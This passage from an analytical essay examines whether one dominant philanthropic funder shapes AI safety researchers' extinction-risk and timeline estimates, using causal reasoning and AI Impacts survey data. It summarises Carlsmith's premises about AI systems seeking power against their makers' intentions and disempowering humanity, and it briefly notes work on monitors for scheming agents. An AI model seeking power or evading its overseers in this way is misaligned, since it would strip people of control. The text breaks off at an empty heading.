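# Comparing the AI risk and timeline estimates of funded and unfunded researchers

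## The question, the groups and the estimates

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. People in the field often estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and the date by which AI will match humans at most or all work. Journalists repeat these estimates and donors plan around them, so it matters where they come from.

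Most of the field's charitable money comes from one organisation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (hereafter "the funder"). The funder has also published views on how large the risk is and how soon powerful AI will arrive. This makes people suspect that researchers whose salaries depend on the funder might come to repeat its views, or even believe them. One way to check is to compare the estimates of people the funder pays with those of safety researchers paid by someone else and those of machine learning researchers in general.

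Some people suspect that funding biases estimates of AI risk upwards, while others suspect the opposite. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints about a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had taken money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism (a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources). Some researchers thought this had biased the questions towards extinction. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, replied that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the extinction thesis, and that beliefs inside AI Impacts were "more all over the place than people think".

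Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, makes the opposite complaint. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), which he posted as a draft for others to refute, he claims that the funder's timelines were too long and its estimates of ruin too low, that these beliefs controlled the funding, and that the funder promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs".

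Drifting towards the funder's view can raise or lower a researcher's risk estimate. If the funder's figure is 10%, a researcher who privately thinks 1% drifts up, and one who privately thinks 60% drifts down. A study that only tested whether grantees worry more than other people would miss the downward drift.

### How much of the money comes from one place

The funder grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of the funder's budget. It began paying for AI safety work in 2015. The most recent accounting of the whole field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026.

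| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32M | about $138M |

By the table's totals, the funder accounts for roughly 72% of the listed money in 2025 and roughly 54% of what donors expect to give in 2026. The funder's own count for 2025 is lower than the table's $409 million. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Emily Oehlsen, who runs this grantmaking, puts commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on the way for 2026. Using $351 million in the table lowers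 the funder's 2025 share only slightly, to about 69%.

The drop to 54% deserves some scepticism. The largest new row is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, and as of November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Without that row, the funder's expected share is about 62%. Some other rows are also less independent than they look. Manifund records that Moskovitz personally put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, 46% of the round's total.

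The table, however, leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams. The funder therefore dominates AI safety *philanthropy*, which pays for only some of the jobs in AI safety.

The funder also influences how other donors give. Its staff advise dozens of AI safety donors, some with billions to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), a recruiting post by one of its grantmakers. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and it asks other donors to correct the two organisations' blind spots. It adds that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A 2026 forum post, *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares the funder's position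 in some of its fields to a monopsony, a market with one buyer and many sellers, but also lists other donors who are active in AI safety.

### Three groups, and why the borders blur

Here, a *grantee* is a person or organisation that the funder pays, directly or through a body it supports. A *safety researcher outside the network* works on AI safety but is paid by a company, a government, a university or other donors. A *general machine learning researcher* is someone who has published papers at the main AI conferences and is surveyed regardless of any interest in safety.

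These definitions are hard to apply. The funder's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. An engineer at either organisation may never have spoken to a grantmaker, but the engineer's job depends on the grant being renewed. FAR.AI, another research organisation, is harder to classify. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its principal supporters as the funder, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Georgetown University centre called CSET, and a fund that the AI companies' industry body supports. CSET also receives grants from the funder. A FAR.AI researcher should therefore count as partly funded, though the answer may differ between two colleagues if different grants pay for their projects.

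Training programmes make it even harder to separate funded from unfunded researchers. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and its alumni make up "a meaningful portion of safety staff" at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. If a form asks only for a researcher's current employer, a MATS alumna at an AI company will look like a safety researcher outside the network, as will a company employee who once held one of the funder's scholarships or career-transition grants.

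BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with a three-year, $25.6 million grant from the funder, has started making its own grants. It had made 1,276 by November 2026, and since September it has also run the career-transition programme that the funder used to run. Some recipients of these small grants may not know that the money comes from the funder.

People move in the other direction too. Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, who did much of the funder's big-picture work on AI, all left in 2025. Cotra now sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI, along with the head of another AI safety fund. A researcher with a Schmidt grant is outside the network by definition, but the same few people can still judge their work.

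General machine learning researchers are the group that overlaps least with the others. AI Impacts draws its sample from authors at six venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR). Safety researchers also publish at those venues, so the sample probably includes a few grantees.

All of this suggests recording funding as a history and a proportion. A yes-or-no box loses too much.

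The word "unfunded" is also a problem, because almost nobody in these groups is unfunded, and their funders have interests. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names eleven recipients of more than $5 million through the industry-backed fund, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch scheming AI agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so even a government grant can include company money.

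Company staff have the most at stake personally. According to the CEO's letter, safety staff at the big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. Such pay may include shares. Shareholders have some incentive to believe that powerful AI is close, since that makes their shares valuable, and that it will be safe, since the opposite belief invites regulation. To avoid this kind of conflict itself, the funder announced in October 2026 that by default neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a stake in the for-profit AI companies they invest in. The equity goes to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that the funder has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants might affect.

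If grantees and company staff gave different estimates, then, the gap could come from either paymaster. Company researchers cannot serve as a neutral baseline.

### The two numbers

The *risk estimate* is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. For example, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the survey that drew the complaints above, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version of their question asked how probable it is that future advances in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a similarly severe and permanent way.

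A *timeline estimate* is a date, or a probability by a date, for AI that matches humans across most or all work. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The year at which a person reaches 50% is that person's median, the figure people usually quote. The same survey also asked about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when machines could take over every occupation. Respondents gave dates decades apart for HLMI and FAOL, even though the two sound nearly equivalent, so a comparison between groups has to use the same wording for each group.

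### What the funder itself has said

If funding moves grantees' estimates towards the funder's, the funder must have an estimate of its own. The natural candidates come from two pieces of research by its staff.

The timeline estimate comes from Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then forecast when somebody could afford that much. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Cotra's median date was about 2050 in the 2020 report. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, with roughly a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. *What Happened With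 Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing the AI boom but judges that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

For the risk it is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith breaks the danger into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
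2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage.
5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

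Carlsmith multiplied the six probabilities to get about 5%, then raised the figure to more than 10% in May 2022. Carlsmith called the original estimate "highly-unstable" and said the main aim was to lay out the arguments for debate, not to push for a specific number.

Neither figure exactly matches the survey questions. Carlsmith's estimate covers only systems that seek power against their makers' intentions, and only the period up to 2070, while the question from Grace and colleagues covers any route to disaster and sets no deadline. Cotra's date is for explosive growth, which could come before or after machines can do every task. A grantee who answers "10%" to the survey is therefore close to the funder's number but may not agree with Carlsmith.

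The funder's views, which serve as the benchmark, also change. In two years its researchers brought their estimated date forward by a decade and at least doubled their estimate of the risk. Its leaders' views have changed again since then. In the CEO's letter of March 2026, Alexander Berger, who had at first doubted that AI work was as important as colleagues thought, wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than Berger had. In September 2026 Oehlsen wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, but didn't give a median. Any claim that a grantee's views have moved closer to the funder's therefore needs to specify a date and whose view at the funder is meant.

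### Five ways a gap could arise

Suppose that a survey found grantees closer to the funder's numbers than other researchers are. At least five things could explain it.

*Pressure* is a change in what researchers say, or dare to conclude, because their income depends on the funder. For example, a newspaper's car reviewer might go easy on a manufacturer that buys full-page advertisements, even if nobody asks for it. The conditions for pressure exist in AI safety, since grants last a few years and few donors could replace the largest one, but this doesn't show that anyone has changed an estimate because of it. Berger's letter warns against a related habit, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors".

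*Persuasion* is a change in researchers' beliefs because the funder's arguments convinced them. For example, a patient might give up smoking after a doctor explains what it does to the lungs. The doctor is paid, but the patient quits because of the explanation. Similarly, someone who reads all of Carlsmith's report and raises their risk estimate from 2% to 10% has moved towards the funder's view because of the arguments, as one would hope.

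Under *self-selection*, people who already think the risk is high choose to work on it. Members of a volunteer fire brigade probably worry about fire more than their neighbours do, and many worried before they joined.

In *funder selection*, the funder chooses applicants who already share its views and would have held them without the grant. Funders have plenty of room to do this, even without meaning to. Muehlhauser describes staff who give incoming proposals "some creative steering and reshaping" and who, when they see a gap in the field, outline the missing organisation and recruit a founder for it. A founder recruited this way will tend to share the staff's view of the field. Oehlsen reports that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator.

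The last explanation, *shared exposure*, does not depend on funding. Members of a group have read the same arguments, so their opinions are not independent. If thirty pupils learn from a textbook with a misprint, they will all make the same error in the exam, and their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. BlueDot's courses alone had enrolled more than 4,500 people by late 2025, and many people who never applied for a grant have read Cotra's report.

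One career can include all five. A student who already worries about AI takes a BlueDot course and does the same reading as everyone else on it. She wins a funded fellowship, partly because she sees the problem much as the selectors do. During the fellowship, she works through Carlsmith's premises and finds most of them convincing. Two years later, she has a draft that puts the risk at 1%, and her employer's grant is up for renewal in the spring.

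## What a difference between groups can show

Finding out how funding affected the researcher with the 1% draft would require knowing what she would have written if somebody else had paid her, which nobody can observe. A survey can only compare her with other people, who differ from her in more than their source of income.

*The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, introduces this problem by asking whether hospitals make people healthier. In a 2005 survey, Americans rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). People who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, while people who hadn't averaged 2.07. The people who went to hospital were probably less healthy to begin with, and stayed less healthy than the others even if the treatment helped, so the gap doesn't show that hospitals make people ill.

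### The gap and its two parts

Imagine that each researcher has two possible risk estimates, only one of which anybody ever sees. Y₁ is the estimate she gives if the funder pays her, and Y₀ is the estimate she gives if it doesn't. Let D be 1 for grantees and 0 for other researchers, and let E[...] stand for an average. Then:

```
E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0]  =  E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1]  +  (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

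      observed gap       =   funding effect    +       pre-existing gap
```

The observed gap between funded and unfunded researchers' estimates equals the effect of funding on the funded researchers, plus the gap that would have existed without funding. Economists call this second part "selection bias".

The equation holds for any numbers because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity, the average that grantees would have given without the money. No survey can measure that average. Suppose grantees average 15% and other researchers 8%. If the grantees would have averaged 13% without funding, then funding accounts for 2 of the 7 points between the groups. If they would have averaged 17%, then funding lowered their estimates by 2 points, and the difference would have been 9 points without it.

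Pressure is part of the funding effect. Self-selection and funder selection are part of the pre-existing gap, and so is shared exposure if the reading came before the grant. Persuasion can be part of either. If a grant gives someone the time to read Carlsmith's report and the report changes her mind, that change is part of the funding effect. If she read it as a student and applied for a grant two years later, the change is part of the pre-existing gap. The funder's staff persuaded her in both cases, so the effect of the money differs from the effect of the funder, and researchers have to choose which one to study.

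"Without funding" also needs a definition, because a grantee who lost her grant might move to another donor, join a company, or leave AI safety altogether, and her estimate might differ in each case.

Comparing average estimates can miss drift toward a funder's view, because upward and downward moves can cancel out. If a funder's estimate is 10%, and one grantee moves from 1% to 10% while another moves from 19% to 10%, the grantees' average stays at 10%, but their average distance from the funder's estimate falls from 9 points to zero. The same equation works with Y as the distance from the funder's estimate, which is a better outcome for detecting drift.

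### How selection alone produces a gap

In this invented example, money has no effect. Of 1,000 machine learning researchers, 900 are calm and put the risk at 5%, while 100 are worried and put it at 30%. Calm researchers rarely want to spend a career on the problem, so only 1% of them go into AI safety, compared with half of the worried ones.

The field then consists of 9 calm and 50 worried people, whose estimates average about 26%. The estimates of the 891 calm and 50 worried people outside it average about 6%. A survey would find a gap of 20 points, although nobody has changed their mind or taken any money. In the equation, the funding effect is zero and the pre-existing gap is all 20 points.

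The size of the gap depends heavily on who enters the field. If 10% of the calm researchers joined instead of 1%, the field's average estimate would drop to about 14%, again without anyone changing their mind. So a field's average can move a lot over a few years just because it recruits differently.

People also usually enter in several steps. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes a model of this process by the economist Philip Trammell. People hear an unusual claim along with a first round of arguments. How strong an argument seems to each listener is its true strength plus some random error. Those who find it strong enough stay for the next round, and the rest leave. If each round convinces half of the people who hear it, then of 1,000 people who start, about 60 get through four rounds, and all 60 believe the claim. Everyone who engaged deeply with the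 arguments would then agree with them, even though fifteen out of sixteen people chosen at random would have rejected the case at some point.

Trammell adds that sceptics drop out at different steps of the argument. Each sceptic's objection therefore looks wrong to almost everyone who knows the reply to it, which makes believers feel very secure in their view.

Raemon, a commenter on the post, disagrees that this explains much about AI risk. Raemon held back from the arguments at first, then spent about four years reading the critics' replies and concluded that many of them hadn't addressed the main points. Noosphere89 grants that bad replies are some evidence for the arguments, but thinks the filter is strong enough to keep that evidence weak. Noosphere89 seems right, because people who leave after the first round have little reason to spend years on a careful rebuttal, so we would expect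 weak replies even if the sceptics were correct.

### Entering the field, winning a grant and leaving

Selection continues after people enter the field. Suppose the funder now supports 30 of the 50 worried safety researchers and 3 of the 9 calm ones. Its grantees' estimates average about 28%, and those of the 26 safety researchers it didn't fund average about 24%. Grantees are over 21 points above general researchers but only 3.5 above unfunded safety researchers. Comparing people within the field removes most of the effect of who entered it and leaves the effect of the funder's choices.

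Those choices can change a field without changing any researcher's views. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case from cardiology. Around 1980, researchers disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some counted deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, checked whether the drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quick method. Morganroth's views didn't change after he was funded, so a before-and-after study of him would have found no bias. But the money made him and others like him productive and influential, and their method became the default, even for researchers without company funding. A large trial later showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die.

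Funding can have a large influence on a field even when funded and unfunded researchers don't differ. By the mid-1980s, for example, a survey of cardiologists might have found little difference between the two groups, because funding had shaped the field they both worked in.

Holman and Bruner also built a simulation in which pressure is impossible. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments and update their beliefs on the results, but they use different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better. A company pays for extra experiments by researchers whose methods make its drug look better. Newcomers tend to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. With the company's funding, the group settles on the better treatment less often, and the effect grows as the company spends more. If everybody uses the same method from the start, the company has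 nobody to favour and the effect disappears.

Adding an independent donor doesn't necessarily help, because a donor that backs the most productive researchers will back many whom the company has already made productive. A second donor in AI safety who chose people by their publication record could likewise repeat the first funder's choices. The analogy is imperfect because the AI safety funder isn't selling a drug, but the mechanism requires only a funder with a preference and researchers who differ, not a profit motive.

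Departures also distort the data. Suppose that 10 of the 50 worried safety researchers change their minds and now put the risk at 5%. If everyone stayed, the field's average would fall from 26% to 22%. If 8 of the 10 leave for other work, it falls only to about 25%, and the data no longer show most of the change in opinion. In the cardiology case, the companies cancelled the contracts of Robert Winkle, another early supporter of the quick method, after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. A later survey of funded researchers would not include him. Colleagues who heard about the contracts might also have become more careful about what they published, in which case the funder's selection would have created pressure on them.

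### When "controlling for exposure" goes wrong

One remedy is to ask everyone what they have read and compare grantees only with unfunded researchers who have read the same things. Whether this helps depends on how the reading is causally related to the funding and to the estimates.

A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. Someone who read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, before the funder paid for any AI safety work, may have become worried and later applied for a grant because of the book. Controlling for the book removes a spurious effect of funding. A *mediator* is a step between the cause and the outcome. If the funder's own report changed a researcher's mind, controlling for the report removes the persuasion that the study was meant to measure.

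In a hypothetical group of 100 grantees and 100 other researchers, people who have read a certain report put the risk at 15%, and people who haven't put it at 5%. If 80 of the grantees and 20 of the others have read it, the grantees' estimates average 13% and the others' average 7%. Comparing readers only with readers, and non-readers only with non-readers, removes this 6-point gap.

If a stranger wrote the report years ago and its readers went on to seek grants, zero is the correct estimate of funding's effect. But if everyone started at 5% and the funder gave its own report to its new grantees, funding raised their average by 6 points through persuasion, and the adjustment removes that whole effect. The survey answers are the same in both cases, so we can distinguish the cases only by checking who wrote the report and the dates.

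The same reading can play both roles, depending on the question. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, gives the general rule that if A affects both Z and Y, and Z also affects Y, then a study of Z's effect on Y must adjust for A, but a study of A's total effect on Y must not adjust for Z. Here, A is reading the funder's report, Z is getting a grant, and Y is the risk estimate. A study of the grant's effect should therefore adjust for whether researchers had read the report beforehand, but a study of the report's total effect should not adjust for the grant, because the report may have influenced the estimate partly by leading to the grant.

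Courses make the sorting harder. A BlueDot course may assign students a text that nobody at the funder wrote, but the funder helped pay for the course.

Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for a mediator can exaggerate or reverse an effect, although researchers often assume it can only make the effect look too small. In their simulated example, more education leads to less smoking, which lowers the risk of breast cancer, while other consequences of education raise it. Overall, the more educated women had a 2-point higher risk. Adjusting for smoking increased the difference to 13 points.

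The same could happen here. If a grant raises someone's estimate by 6 points through reading and lowers it by 4 points through hands-on work with AI models, the total effect is +2 points, but a study that controls for reading would report −4 points.

Surveying only people who still work on AI safety also, in effect, adjusts for whether someone stayed in the field. Staying may depend both on having a grant and on being worried. Smit and colleagues call such a common effect a *collider*, and warn that controlling for one can create a false link between its causes. Suppose that 100 grantees and 100 researchers without grants each split evenly between risk estimates of 5% and 30%. All the grantees stay. Of the others, all the worried people stay but only a fifth of the calm ones do, because they have neither a grant nor much worry to keep them in the field. Grantees now average 17.5% and the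 remaining unfunded researchers about 26%. Funding seems to have made people calmer, but it only kept more of the calm people in the field.

### What each explanation predicts

A single survey gives one gap, and all five explanations can produce one. They differ in what else they predict.

| Explanation | Views before the grant | Anonymous against public answers | Distance from the funder's number | Views after the money ends |
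|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Similar to those of comparable people who never get a grant | Public answers are closer to the funder's | Shrinks once money is in prospect, from above and from below | Drift back, unless the person hopes for another grant |
| Persuasion | Change when the person meets the funder's arguments, which may be before the grant | Same | Shrinks most among people who studied the arguments | Stay, until new evidence or arguments arrive |
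| Self-selection | Already more worried than other researchers | Same | No reason to be small, and many may be well above | Stay |
| Funder selection | Already closer to the funder's than those of rejected applicants | Same | Small from the start | Stay |
| Shared exposure | Similar to those of unfunded people who did the same reading | Same | Small only if the shared reading points to that number | Stay |

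Of the explanations considered here, only pressure from funders predicts a difference between anonymous and public answers, but this test isn't conclusive. People might adjust their public answers to please colleagues or journalists rather than the funder. Pressure can also affect what researchers believe, as well as what they say. A researcher who avoids any line of thought that would end her job will give the same answer in private as in public.

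Researchers' views from before a grant make it possible to distinguish selection from later changes. Those views must have been recorded before the researchers thought of applying, because applicants may start to adapt while writing the proposal. Views recorded after the grant ends may reflect the influence of a new source of income, as when a former grantee joins an AI company.

To measure how far grantees' estimates are from the funder's, a study needs a dated estimate from the funder and a comparison group over the same period. If AI progress shortens everyone's timeline estimates, those of the grantees and the funder will move together even if neither influences the other.

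Self-selection and shared exposure are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because worried people seek out reading about AI risk, which itself makes people worried. An experiment that assigned this reading to people who hadn't chosen it would help. A study that followed the same people through a change in funding could test several of the other predictions at once.

### Grantees who are more alarmed than the funder

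A grantee might put the risk at 40% when the best-known number from the funder's staff is Carlsmith's "more than 10%". If she were adjusting her answer to please the funder, she would lower it. Her estimate fits self-selection much better, because worried people enter the field and some are more worried than their funders. If many grantees' estimates are far above the funder's, simple pressure to agree can't be the main reason they are worried.

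It could still have had some effect. She might privately think 60% but have lowered her stated estimate to 40%. Yudkowsky's complaint about the funder gives a reason to look for this kind of shift, but only her earlier or anonymous answers could show it.

Most people who work on AI risk would need another job if the risk were negligible, whoever pays them. This gives the whole field a reason to find the risk large, even if no one wants to match a particular donor's number. Safety researchers paid by other donors would feel this pressure equally, so it can't explain a gap between them and the funder's grantees. It is also weaker for people with other options, and many machine learning engineers could earn more elsewhere. One could just as easily argue that company researchers have a reason to find the risk small, so either argument needs evidence that the incentive affects estimates.

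### Is a gap evidence of bias?

A gap between funded and unfunded researchers' estimates is evidence that funding biases them, but usually weak evidence. Suppose the initial probability that funding noticeably biases grantees' estimates is 20%, and that a gap is certain if it does but still 80% likely if it doesn't, because of selection. Finding a gap should then raise the probability of bias from 20% to about 24%. A more specific finding would be stronger evidence. For example, it would be hard to explain by selection if grantees' public answers clustered tightly around the funder's estimate and their anonymous answers didn't.

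There is also a more practical case for paying attention to who funds whom. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give and how well they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what other experts think of their competence, including formal credentials
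- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman argues that if a layperson has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other, and no other reason to prefer either, the layperson should trust the unbiased one more. Interests can distort experts' sincere opinions as well as lead them to lie. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is also a difference between groups, and some of it could have arisen because companies sponsored studies of drugs that already looked promising.

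AI safety rarely meets the conditions of Goldman's rule, because grantees and company researchers both have interests. Goldman is more concerned about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating evidence to attract money. Outsiders have trouble detecting such a bias because the other experts they might consult share it.

The other kinds of evidence also have problems here. As Trammell's model predicts, believers who have heard every round of argument will usually have an answer ready, so winning a debate is weaker evidence than it seems. A second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert would have followed the first whether or not the claim was true. Goldman notes that credentials partly reflect agreement with the people who award them. In AI safety, the funder pays for many of the fellowships that serve as credentials.

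The usual reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. In the invented example with 1,000 researchers, the 100 worried researchers might be right, and might have entered the field because they understood the problem first. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Carlsmith's six premises would be just as strong or weak if a volunteer had written them, so anyone able to assess them can ignore who paid for the report.

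Most people can't fully assess the arguments, though, and rely partly on whether experts believe them. For these people, how the experts came to their beliefs does matter. An expert's opinion is useful evidence to the extent that she would have thought otherwise if the claim were false. If she would have said 10% whatever the evidence showed, because of her grant or because the funder only picks people who say 10%, then her estimate is very weak evidence for a layperson, although 10% could still be right.

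## Surveys of general machine learning researchers

Whether grantees' estimates are unusual depends on what machine learning researchers in general think. The usual source is a series of surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared by June 2026. The newest published answers therefore date from October 2023, and people still rely on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, includes the 2023 survey's date for human-level AI among its key findings.

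Grace and colleagues did not compare respondents by who funds them, so their survey can't show whether funding changes anyone's estimate. It provides only baseline estimates, which vary a good deal with the wording of the question.

### How the survey worked

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published at one of the six venues in 2022. They had 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. Before the main mailing, they offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The group offered money had a substantially higher response rate, so they offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

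The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, because an email about human extinction might have attracted people who already worry about it. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey would cover risk, since the emails named some of the authors and linked to earlier surveys.

The survey is a good test of how much a question's wording affects the answers. Most respondents saw a random subset of the questions, and when a question had several versions, they saw one at random. The groups that saw different versions were therefore similar on average, so any clear difference between their answers must come from the wording.

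### The risk estimates

Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about extinction, shown in the first three rows below. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wordings. The last row covers a separate question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

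| Probability of | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

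Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so the outcome in the second row can't be more likely than the one in the first. But its median estimate is twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

The doubling of the median overstates how much the two sets of answers differ. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the first version, compared with 51% on the second. Those shares fall on either side of one half, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% even though the answers are similar. If a survey found a median of 10% among grantees and 5% among other researchers, the real difference could be just as small. Comparing whole distributions would avoid this problem.

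The mean answer to the first version was about three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Carlsmith's "more than 10%" is therefore above the general researchers' median but probably below their mean. A critic could cite the median to argue that the funder is alarmist, or the mean to argue that it is complacent.

The mean in the last row is only 9%, even though respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, which should raise the risk if anything. Having to assign probability to good and middling outcomes as well may have lowered their answers. Some respondents may also have counted permanent disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". Grace acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the estimated risk is literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster.

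The forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), whom Grace and colleagues cite, found a far larger wording effect among college graduates. The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers would shift so much. Those who have thought a lot about AI risk have presumably seen other small probabilities, and they give slightly higher estimates than their colleagues. But worried people also think about the subject more, so this comparison can't establish whether AI researchers would shift as much as the graduates did.

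### Two dates for nearly the same event

For timelines, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate the probability that the milestone has arrived by a given year, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year the average curve crosses 50%.

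That year was 2047 for HLMI (1,714 respondents) and 2116 for FAOL (774 respondents). Respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, although it should come at about the same time or earlier, because machines that can do every task should also be able to take over every occupation. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Only the FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these occupations first may well have made full automation seem more distant. Respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical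 work than tasks do, or have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although they were asked to ignore adoption.

The averaging can also turn small disagreements into large gaps. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years. Suppose 55 out of 100 people are certain a milestone will arrive by 2040 and 45 say it never will. The average curve passes 50% by 2040. If ten people switch from 2040 to "never", the curve reaches only 45% by then, and the 50% date moves to 100 million years away. Real answers are less extreme, but a group with a few more sceptics can still have a much later date. A comparison between grantees and others should therefore also report the spread of individual medians.

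Even with one definition, estimates depended on the question's format. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Anyone who treated Cotra's 2040 median for transformative AI as a date for HLMI could choose a format to show either that the funder agreed with the field or that its estimate was 17 years earlier.

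The date of a survey also matters. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for FAOL from 2164 to 2116. If grantees answered a survey a year after general researchers did, the gap between their estimates could be due entirely to developments during that year.

### Differences between respondents

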